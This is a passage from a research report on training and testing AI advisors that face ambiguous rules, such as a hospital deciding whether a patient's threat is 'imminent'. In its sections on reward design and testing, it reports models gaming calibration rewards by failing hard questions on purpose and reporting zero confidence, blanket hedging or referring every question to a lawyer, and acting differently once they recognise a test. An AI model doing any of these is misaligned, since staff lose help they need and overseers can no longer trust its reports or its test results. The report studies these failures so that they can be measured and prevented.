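The abortion studies suggest that an advisor should raise a real ambiguity early, while the person still has choices, and say at the same time which parts of the law are settled. A Texas doctor who hears only that "life-threatening" is open to interpretation may wait until the patient develops sepsis, but has a reason to act sooner if also told that the danger need not be imminent. If the real obstacle is fear of prosecution, the advisor should say so and help the doctor reach the hospital's lawyer, because more analysis of the wording won't remove that fear.

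The alert studies give another reason not to mention an ambiguity that wouldn't change what the person does, even when the subject is serious. If a patient closely matches one of the medical board's nine examples, her doctor doesn't need a note on the meaning of "life-threatening". A doctor does need that note when the patient is newly pregnant and has uncontrolled blood pressure, because the course doesn't cover that case.

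A risk of very serious harm may justify more false flags, but only while people still read the flags. Each month, a hospital could have its lawyer review a sample of the advisor's flagged and unflagged answers and count the flags that mattered and the ambiguities the advisor missed. The hospital couldn't get either number from the override rate alone.

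## Training a model to report doubt accurately

A hospital whose AI advisor raises too many doubts, or misses real ones, can rewrite the instructions it gives the model. Instructions help somewhat, as the experiments on hedging found, but they work against habits the model acquired in training. Most methods for changing those habits come from research on factual questions, and disputed rules raise additional problems.

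### Why guessing pays

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam in which a student loses nothing by guessing. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers tune and select models to do well on such tests, which favours models that guess. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

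The same scoring would discourage an advisor from mentioning that a rule is open to dispute. Suppose a test includes the night manager's question, with "yes" as the correct answer. A flat "yes" earns the point, while "Probably, but lawyers disagree about 'imminent'" earns the same point at best and may get nothing from a strict grader. This argument goes further than Kalai and colleagues do, since their definition of an error doesn't cover ambiguity that depends on unstated context, such as when someone asks about phones but means landlines.

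### Charging for wrong answers

Their remedy is to deduct points for mistakes and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. A model with confidence c that answers can expect a score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80 per cent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 per cent sure loses 0.2.

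Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried an equivalent scheme on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 factual questions. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

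The researchers also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's result from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer chasing a high score would have dropped it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised the result from 0.18 to 0.30. The researchers tested only finished models and didn't train any on the penalties.

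An advisor's threshold should be based on the harms. With the invented losses used earlier, the manager's threshold for warning was 0.2, which corresponds to a penalty of a quarter of a point. A developer who set the penalty at 3 for every question would train the advisor not to recommend a warning when it should. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harms impractical for general tests, because the harms vary with the use. A hospital training an advisor for its own staff has a narrower problem, though it would still have to agree on the losses.

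### Scoring a stated confidence

A trainer can also have the model state a probability and score that number. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability q and what happened, counted as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it wasn't. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q²

| Stated probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
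| 1.0 | 0.30 |

The formula simplifies to 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². The model can't avoid the 0.21, which reflects real uncertainty, but any exaggeration or understatement adds to the penalty. Scoring rules like this one, which give an honest report the best expected score, are called proper.

Squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome is essential. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, an honest 0.7 would be penalized 0.42 on average and a claim of certainty only 0.30, so the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence. Even a proper scoring rule provides only an incentive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cautions that such a rule doesn't guarantee that the finished model will be calibrated.

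### Calibration rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about a question, answer it and state its confidence. The model received 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between its confidence and that score. A correct answer at 0.7 confidence therefore earns 0.91, and a wrong one loses 0.49.

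The point for a correct answer removes the incentive to be wrong on purpose. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model with only this penalty, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Models in their experiments sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the extra point, if a well-calibrated model's answer has chance p of being right, the expected reward is p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward.

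Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table shows the model's average calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six unfamiliar sets |
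|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. When the model trained for correctness was prompted to analyse its uncertainty, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. But the model trained with the reward still had a large error, 0.21, on unfamiliar questions. Its confidences in contradictory answers to those questions also added up to more than 1, as if an advisor gave the narrow reading of "imminent" 60 per cent and the wide one 70 per cent. An advisor trained on general knowledge and sold for privacy law would probably have similar problems.

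Several 2026 papers modify this reward. *RL-ARC* adds the model's stated confidence in its reasoning to its confidence in the answer. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* compares the stated confidence with the share of correct answers in a group of attempts, which is less noisy than a single right or wrong result. Tan and colleagues show how to adjust the reward so that it punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. They also prove that a large family of sound rewards, including the one above, is equivalent to scoring the model under the t/(1 − t) scheme at many thresholds at once.

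### Hedges that match the model's own doubt

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning trains the wording directly and needs no answer key. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, built the training data in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 trivia questions.
2. For each answer, estimate how often the model's other answers agree with it.
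3. Turn that share into a phrase, using a table based on how people understand such phrases. A share from 0.55 to 0.70 becomes "likely", and anything above 0.90 becomes "certain".
4. Rewrite the answer to include the phrase.

They then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Their measure of faithfulness is 1 when hedges match the model's consistency perfectly and 0.5 when the two are unrelated. Three models started at 0.52 or 0.53 and reached 0.71 to 0.79. Asking the original models to express uncertainty raised their scores to only 0.55 to 0.59. The largest model lost between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the question set. Adding the hedge as a separate sentence at the end worked less well than including it within the answer.

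This training could help with the problem that two managers who ask the same question may receive opposite answers. If 14 of 20 runs produce the answer "permitted", the tuned model should usually say that the rule likely permits the warning, and in the other six runs that the rule is unlikely to forbid it. The replies would then agree, though the experiment did not include legal questions.

The weakness of this method is that the hedge reflects only how consistently the model answers. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer every time on most of the split appeals described earlier, so it would have learned to say "certain" on those appeals. A model that had mistaken the 2021 proposal for current law would also learn to state its mistake with certainty. A calibration reward would penalize that mistake, but only if the trainer had the right answer.

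Faithful tuning also has to teach models to distinguish between different hedges, which they mostly don't do. Liu and Cohan found that Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked its hedges fairly consistently from one task to another, with a correlation of 0.86. But the correlation fell to 0.39 when they left out sentences without any hedge, so much of the apparent consistency was just the difference between hedging and not hedging.

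A trainer could also combine the two methods by applying the Brier penalty to the confidence that the model's words convey. Tao and colleagues built a small program that estimates how much confidence people think a hedged sentence expresses. Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, half that of GPT-5, and it runs fast enough to use during training. But they discarded ratings far from the average, so the program estimates a typical reader's interpretation and doesn't capture how much readers differ.

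### When there is no answer key

The experiments with calibration rewards all relied on an answer key. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that each question has a "deterministic and well-defined set of correct answers". No such key exists for whether a weekend threat is "imminent". A trainer would need a substitute, and none of the training experiments above used the substitutes described below.

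A trainer could score the model against the judgments of a panel of lawyers. If 12 of 20 health lawyers think the rule permits the warning, and each score uses the answer of one lawyer drawn at random, a report of 0.6 would minimise the expected Brier penalty. But 20 lawyers are a small sample, and the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent. Votes also do not show how close each lawyer found the question. If all 20 thought the wide reading only slightly stronger, all 20 would vote yes and the model would learn to report certainty. Asking each lawyer for a probability would fix that but would not correct any leaning they share. Lawyers who work for hospitals, for example, may be more cautious than a court would be, and the model would copy their caution.

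Later court rulings are firmer evidence of what a rule means. A trainer could reward the model for predicting decisions issued after its training data ended. But people rarely litigate clear cases, so a model trained on rulings may report doubt even where a rule is clear. Some urgent decisions, such as a midnight warning to a threatened person, may never reach a court. Rulings also arrive late, and the rule's wording may have changed by then. Each ruling shows which side won but not whether the losing argument was reasonable, although the model could still learn sensible odds over many cases.

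An agency or a hospital could instead write guidance on how to read the term, and the trainer could label answers accordingly. Guidance made models agree more on some rules in the 56-rule study, but that agreement doesn't settle the law. The model learns the reading in the guidance, and would be confidently wrong if a court chose a different one. This is least worrying for a hospital's own policies, because the hospital can decide what they mean. For the federal rule, the label should record that the hospital's lawyer takes the wide reading, without presenting it as settled law.

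For a word like "imminent", the best of these options seems to be probabilities from a varied panel of lawyers, checked against rulings where they exist.

The trainer could also reward the model for listing a rule's possible readings. In the closest experiment, which was in medicine, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give three possible diagnoses with a confidence for each (*Reaching Beyond the Mode*). Its sets of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one. However, the accuracy of the top answer fell from 0.55 to 0.43. A manager who reads only the first line would be worse off with that result, though on another set of questions the top answer was no less accurate.

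In this medical data, several diagnoses can count as correct because each is plausible given the facts. Similarly, two readings of a rule can both be defensible even though a court would adopt only one. A trainer therefore has to decide whether the model's confidence in a reading means the chance that it is defensible or the chance that a court would adopt it. Only the chances of being defensible can add up to more than 1 across the readings.

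### Earning reward by hedging everything

A model can also learn to be too cautious. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested would have scored higher by declining every question. A trainer who used that score as a reward could produce an advisor that refers every question to a lawyer. Human graders can cause the same problem, because it is hard to mark "consult a lawyer" as wrong.

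The incentive can also affect only the hard questions. Tan and colleagues doubled the weight of the Brier penalty while leaving the reward for correctness at 1 point. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better by failing on purpose and reporting zero confidence. On one set of questions, accuracy was 53 per cent on the easy questions and 10 per cent on the hard ones, compared with 63 and 21 per cent after training for correctness alone. An advisor trained this way could seem fine on routine questions and give up on disputed ones.

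A calibration check alone might not reveal blanket hedging. Suppose an advisor is right 95 per cent of the time on clear rules and 55 per cent on unclear ones, and staff ask about both equally often. If it reports 75 per cent every time, its confidence matches its overall accuracy, but staff can't tell which answers to doubt. The Brier penalty is lower if the advisor reports 95 and 55 per cent separately (0.15 on average, against 0.19). But adding a stock caveat or a needless referral doesn't affect the penalty, because neither changes the stated number.

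Separate penalties could fill this gap. The trainer would penalize the advisor for *needless doubt* when it raises an ambiguity that wouldn't change what the person does, and for *missed doubt* when it fails to mention one that would. In the earlier invented set of 1,000 questions, 50 have a second reading that matters. Both columns of totals use a penalty of 1 point for needless doubt.

| Advisor | Missed doubts | Needless doubts | Total if a missed doubt costs 4 | Total if it costs 20 |
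|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Cautious | 5 | 190 | 210 | 290 |
| Selective | 10 | 19 | 59 | 219 |
| Flags nothing | 50 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |

When the penalty for a missed doubt is 4 points, an advisor that never mentions ambiguity does slightly better than the cautious one, so a trainer who sets this penalty too low could teach a model not to mention ambiguity. The cautious advisor does better than the selective one only if the penalty for a missed doubt is more than about 34 times the penalty for a needless one.

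An advisor that refers every question could avoid both penalties, so training needs a separate penalty for delay. If the hospital's lawyer answers one call in four and the advisor loses 1 point for each unanswered referral, referring all 1,000 questions loses it 750 points. The penalty should rise as the deadline gets closer. If it is too high from the start, the advisor will learn never to ask.

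These three penalties are a proposal. None of the experiments above tested them together, and the hospital's lawyers and clinicians would have to decide how large each penalty should be.

### A number without a next step

An advisor could pass every numerical check without telling the night manager what it is unsure about. "There is a 60 per cent chance that the rule permits a warning" might be perfectly calibrated, but the doubt could be about the word "imminent" or about what the nurse heard. The number and the Brier penalty would be the same in both cases.

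A trainer could give a model credit for raising a doubt only when it names the disputed word and explains how the answer depends on that word's meaning. The reply should also name a fact that would change the advice and something the manager can do now. The model may still learn to name a word in every reply, even when the word's meaning doesn't affect the advice.

One way to check whether the advisor has identified the real source of its doubt is to change the question. If the doubt comes from the word "imminent", the advisor should become nearly certain when the patient is already on his way to the target. It should also become more confident if the trainer replaces "imminent" with "reasonably foreseeable" in a hypothetical version of the rule. If its confidence hardly changes, the explanation did not identify the source of its doubt and should receive no reward. This check is also untested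 in the work described above, but it doesn't require knowing the correct answer to the original dispute.

Some researchers have already based a model's reward on its effect on a reader rather than on the number it gives. Damani and colleagues describe work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues in which a model's reward depended on how confident a listener judged it to be. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Band and colleagues to judge a statement of confidence by whether it lets people make calibrated predictions. In the night manager's case, the reward would depend on whether a reader picks the right next step before the patient leaves. A second model could stand in for the reader during training, but a hospital would still need trials with people because the model wouldn't reproduce the effects of tiredness or fear of losing a job.

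## Testing an advisor with people and a clock

A researcher needs a list of right answers to measure how often an advisor misreads a rule, but no such list exists for a word like "imminent". Some legal scholars think this rules out experiments on AI interpretation. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) reply in *Generative Gap Filling* by creating a list of right answers from contracts.

### Hiding a clause and asking readers to predict it

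Arbel and Hoffman took three real, signed contracts and hid one clause of each from readers. They described a dispute that the clause would settle and asked readers to predict the result from the rest of the contract. In one dispute, a talent agency had booked a concert for a rapper, who fell and couldn't perform. Readers chose among four answers on whether the agency still earned its commission. Under the hidden clause, it did unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

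| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Lay people (465) | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges (48) | 59% |
| Six AI models | 88% |
| The same models, given only the contract's title | 68% |

The contract's text clearly helped the models, but they could often guess the answer from knowing how such deals usually go. Relying on that knowledge also made them worse at unusual terms. In a second test with 119 commercial contracts, mostly from 2026, the models were right 87 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 94 per cent when the hidden clause followed the ordinary market or legal default and 60 per cent when it reversed the default. A model sorted the clauses, so the split is only suggestive. A hospital policy that departs from common practice is therefore a good place to look for an advisor's mistakes.

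Lawyers made the same kind of error. They did worse than lay people on a contract for bottles because many assumed the buyer owed money only for signed orders. That arrangement is common, but these parties had agreed to a different one.

All six models chose the same answer for 89 of the 119 contracts, and 87 of those 89 answers were right. Agreement was a much weaker sign of a right answer on the split appeals described earlier, probably because judges had disagreed about those cases, whereas each contract had a written answer.

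Hiding a clause works as a test only if the people who wrote the text had settled the point. Arbel and Hoffman say their results reveal little about gaps that the parties left because they couldn't agree. The department that wrote the health privacy rule left "imminent" undefined, so there is no definition to hide. A hospital could still use the method on its own new policies, which a model can't have seen in training. It would have to check that no other passage reveals the answer. In the rapper's contract, for example, a cancellation didn't affect the agency's right to commission under another section.

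### Courts and expert panels

Court decisions are an alternative answer key, but they are more useful for checking an advisor's odds over hundreds of cases than for marking one answer wrong, because a single decision is noisy. Arbel and Hoffman cite an experiment in which US federal judges read the same case file, except for a legally irrelevant change in the defendant's identity. That change moved the share who upheld the earlier ruling by 45 percentage points.

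A panel of experts can show which questions have an agreed answer. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for medical urgency. Five emergency physicians independently judged each of 667 cases on a four-level scale, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. They could mark two neighbouring levels as equally defensible. They largely agreed on 450 cases and split on the other 217, where their agreement was close to what chance would produce. The researchers kept the split cases as a separate test and added 247 cases with existing labels to the agreed ones.

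On the split cases, none of the 12 models tested closely matched the spread of the physicians' opinions, and the models' repeated answers generally varied less than the physicians' judgements. But the models may understand a dispute better than this suggests. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' conflicting ratings and asked it to explain the disagreement and choose a level. A physician who reviewed 20 of the hardest cases rated the model's explanations 4.75 out of 5 on average, but agreed with its choice of level in only 10 cases and with the panel's middle rating in only six.

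A panel of health lawyers could sort questions about "imminent" in the same way, with "both readings are defensible" as one of the options. A researcher can mark the advisor right or wrong on the questions where the lawyers agree. On the others, the researcher should check whether the advisor identified the word they disagreed about.

### What existing tests measure

*HealthBench* tests models on 5,000 health conversations. Medical experts wrote the grading criteria, and a judge model applies them to the replies. Its seven themes include emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty, which are close to the night manager's problem. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower and that their behaviour in emergencies was still unreliable.

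The mix of cases makes some of Linzmayer and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They reused HealthBench's emergency-referral conversations, and 188 of the 250 with a single clear answer were true emergencies. An advisor that sent everyone to the emergency department would have been right 75 per cent of the time, while the 12 models averaged 79 per cent. Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a test of safety in diagnosis, deals with this by comparing models with a policy of escalating every patient. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score of 20 models, at 73.5, though the next four scored too close to it to be reliably distinguished. Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, worse than escalating everyone. A legal test should include a similar baseline, an advisor that always replies "ask a lawyer".

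Other researchers test whether models decline to answer when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) has 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable because a fact is missing, a premise is false or the user's intent is unclear. Models trained to reason at length abstained 24 per cent less than the models they were built from. All of those models are now old, but *TIAR* (2026) has somewhat newer results for six of the question sets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 56 to 100 per cent of the questions where it should have, depending on the set, and GPT-5.2 on 36 to 96 per cent.

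Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or adds a caveat. An advisor could get a perfect score on the unanswerable questions by putting the same disclaimer under every reply. Its precision score would fall, because the disclaimers on answerable questions would also count as abstentions, but neither score shows whether the reader learns what the advisor is unsure about.

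Current models also differ greatly in how readily they abstain, whatever the question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports multiple-choice results for eight models. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63 per cent of the time. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only five percentage points on average.

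If test questions come in pairs that need different responses, an advisor can't score well by always responding the same way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, wrote 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents. In each pair, a single change turns a task the agent should carry out into one it should refuse or query. An agent earns credit only by getting both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 per cent. A pair for the night manager might differ only in whether the patient plans to act tonight or at the weekend, and the advisor would have to raise the question of what "imminent" means only in the second case.

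*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), the closest test to military legal advice, measures models' choice of military actions rather than their advice. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which models acted as nations, and measured how often they struck civilian targets and targets with both civilian and military uses, as well as the average and highest civilian harm they accepted. All three models struck civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. LLaMA-3.1 chose 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

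Drinkall's measures count breaches of a fairly clear prohibition, so they don't depend on each decision having one right answer, and he doesn't claim that each did. The measures don't show whether a model would warn a commander that a rule is open to dispute, or whether the commander would listen. The three models are also well behind current ones.

### Testing under the conditions of use

*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, August 2026) argues that nobody adequately tests the models that help armed forces choose targets. Companies mostly evaluate models in static, controlled settings, and the tests that decide whether a model is safe to sell don't cover military decision support or international law. In use, the model is part of a system that also includes operators, commanders, data and the pace of work. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate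 a target. They want states to prove before deployment that such systems allow the judgement the law requires.

They argue this but don't report a trial of their own. Research on medical triage does support the general point that the form of a test changes its result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine*, reports that OpenAI's health tool understated the urgency of 52 per cent of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) blame the exam-style test, which forced the tool to choose a letter and kept it from asking questions.

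Linzmayer and colleagues found that free conversation can make this error more common. Claude Opus 4.7 understated urgency in 7 per cent of clear cases when it answered by multiple choice and in 26 per cent when it replied in its own words. Models often opened with a mild suggestion, such as calling a doctor, and listed the emergency signs further down. The two tests differed in several ways, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They suggest that a hospital should grade the reply its staff will read, and that a multiple-choice score is a poor substitute.

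### The measures

A useful test of an advisor needs some measures of its answers and others of what people do with them. Four measures cover the answers:

- Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose an advisor gives 60 answers at 90 per cent confidence, of which 80 per cent are right, and 40 answers at 60 per cent confidence, of which 65 per cent are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, and the weighted average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.
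- The error rate among answered questions is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given.
- The missed-flag rate is the share of ambiguous cases in which the advisor doesn't mention an ambiguity that affects the decision.
- The needless-flag rate is the share of clear cases in which it raises one anyway.

The error rate can mislead unless it is reported with the share of questions answered. An advisor that answers 150 of 200 questions and gets 15 wrong has an error rate of 10 per cent. One that answers only the 20 easiest and gets one wrong has an error rate of 5 per cent, but it has left 180 people without help.

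Counting flags also takes judgement. When two of Linzmayer's colleagues rated how much urgency the same replies conveyed, they agreed on only 73 per cent of them. Researchers need to decide in advance what counts as a flag. They might require that a reply name the disputed word and explain how the answer depends on it.

The first measures of people are correct acceptance, the share who follow right advice, and mistaken acceptance, the share who follow wrong advice. Johnson used a stricter version, counting only people whose first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, the typical participant switched 61 per cent of the time with low stakes and 67 per cent with high stakes. This version requires a first answer from everyone, which takes time and may change how they treat the advice. Testers can instead give a separate group no advice, to see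 how many people would have made the same choice anyway.

For ambiguous cases, the researcher can randomly vary which reading the advisor recommends. If 90 per cent of managers give the warning when the advisor favours the wide reading, and 20 per cent do when it favours the narrow one, the advice has changed the rate of warnings by 70 percentage points. Some change is reasonable, since advice should have an effect. But if the change is large and hardly shrinks when the advisor says the readings are nearly equal, that would suggest managers are deferring to the advisor.

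Time to action runs from when the person asks until they act or decide not to. People who never decide stay in the results as missed deadlines. If the researcher dropped them, an advisor that left the slowest third of its users unable to decide would look fast. A short time also isn't an achievement by itself, a point Shoker and Dorsey make about a US defence department claim that an AI assistant cut the time for validating information about civilians by 97 per cent.

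### A trial with night managers

No published experiment combines unclear rules, AI advice, professionals and a deadline. The following design would. Its participants are hospital night managers and nursing supervisors, who might really have to decide whether to warn someone. Each handles 12 cases, which a panel of health lawyers has sorted beforehand:

- four clear cases with correct advice, such as a patient who is leaving now with a knife to find his target;
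- four ambiguous cases, such as the weekend threat;
- four clear cases with wrong advice.

Some of the wrong advice should be too permissive and some too strict. In one case, a patient says he'll get even some day, and the advisor says a warning is allowed because violence is "reasonably foreseeable", which isn't the current rule's wording. In another, the advisor says the hospital may tell only the police, although the paragraph names the target as a permitted recipient. Anyone who reads the paragraph can catch either mistake.

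Participants have either three or 20 minutes. All of them get the text of the rule, a nurse they can phone (played by an actor) and a lawyer whose line goes to voicemail. They act by making a simulated call or recording a decision not to make one. The researchers note whether participants read the rule and what they ask the nurse.

One group gets no advice, and the other three get the same recommendation. The first of these three sees only the recommendation, the second also sees a general disclaimer that AI can be wrong, and the third also sees a flag that names the disputed word and the fact that would change the answer. Some wrong answers should carry no flag, because a real advisor is sometimes wrong without showing any doubt.

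Each participant should see only one kind of advice and one deadline, since people in an earlier experiment kept their hurried habits after the timer was removed. That makes eight groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mistaken acceptance from 60 to 40 per cent, the researchers would need about 94 independent decisions per group. Each person would make four decisions, which aren't independent. If the correlation between them is a moderate 0.3, the researchers would need about 179 decisions per group, or 45 people per group and 360 in all. The timed experiments with pathologists and trauma clinicians were far smaller. Testing only the three-minute deadline would halve the number of participants, but the researchers couldn't then tell how much of the effect came from the deadline.

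### Two advisors with the same accuracy

Suppose a hospital uses a similar trial to compare two advisors under the three-minute deadline. Advisor A answers without qualification, and Advisor B adds a long general disclaimer. The numbers below are invented. Each column covers 300 decisions with an agreed answer, and both advisors give correct advice in the same 240. The swing comes from a further 100 ambiguous cases.

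| Measure | No advice | Advisor A | Advisor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 213 | 243 | 243 |
| Wrong decisions | 72 | 51 | 20 |
| No decision by the deadline | 15 | 6 | 37 |
| Chose what the correct advice recommends (of 240) | 168 (70%) | 228 (95%) | 205 (85%) |
| Chose what the wrong advice recommends (of 60) | 12 (20%) | 42 (70%) | 15 (25%) |
| Swing in ambiguous cases | – | 76 points | 24 points |
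| Median time to action | 130 seconds | 45 seconds | 150 seconds |

The two advisors would score the same on a benchmark of their answers and on a count of correct decisions. But managers followed Advisor A's wrong advice 70 per cent of the time, whereas they would have made the same mistake 20 per cent of the time unaided. With Advisor B, they rarely followed wrong advice but missed the deadline six times as often as with Advisor A.

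If a missed deadline and a wrong decision do equal harm, the advisors tie, because each produces 57 failures. If a missed deadline does more harm, Advisor A is better. In the threat case, the hospital should also separate missed deadlines by whether a warning was allowed, because silence broke no rule when it wasn't.

The hospital must also allow for the trial's deliberately high share of wrong advice, which is a fifth in the table. If a real advisor were wrong 5 per cent of the time and people behaved as in the trial, 91.5 per cent of decisions would be correct with Advisor A and 84.3 per cent with Advisor B. But people who rarely see a mistake may become less watchful than those in the trial.

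The specific flag would be worth adopting if it kept mistaken acceptance near Advisor B's 25 per cent and the time to action near Advisor A's 45 seconds. It could also do neither, for instance if managers spent their three minutes trying to work out for themselves what "imminent" means.

### Stakes, expertise and habit

A trial can't put a real person in danger, so it has to imitate the stakes. Johnson notes that a bonus for overall accuracy, like the one in that experiment, may lower the stakes of each decision. A trial could instead deduct money for each wrong decision, taking four times as much for a wrongful silence as for a wrongful warning, in line with the losses assumed earlier. This still wouldn't reproduce the fear of losing a job. Having a lawyer question participants afterwards about their decisions might come closer, provided their employers never see the results.

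Crowd workers are cheap and could help remove confusing wordings first, but they can't replace the managers. Professionals bring habits that may help or hurt, as the lawyers did with the bottle contract. A manager who has spent ten years in hospitals that never warn anyone may reject correct advice, so the researchers should report results by participants' level of experience. They should also test participants' knowledge of the rule after the cases, because testing it beforehand would prompt them to think about "imminent".

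Habituation is harder to study in one session. A third of the trial's cases are ambiguous, so participants will pay more attention to flags than staff who meet an ambiguous rule once in 20 questions. An early mistake can also affect the rest of the session, so Johnson made the AI's first six recommendations correct for everyone. A longer trial could let staff use the advisor for routine questions for a month and then add the test cases as announced drills. Nobody should slip deliberately wrong advice into questions about real patients.

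The model's behaviour can also differ between a test and ordinary work. A description of a threat that has every relevant fact and one doubtful word looks like a test question, and a model that recognises it as one may flag the doubt more carefully than it would for a manager who types "pt threatened guy, leaving now, can we call him". The trial should use the advisor's replies to messages like that, typos included, which the researchers have collected in advance. They can then compare how often the advisor flags ambiguities in polished cases and in similar questions from the hospital's own records, with patients' details removed. If it flags 80 per cent in the polished cases and 50 per cent in the real messages, the hospital should plan for 50 per cent, whether the model recognised the test or handled the typos badly.
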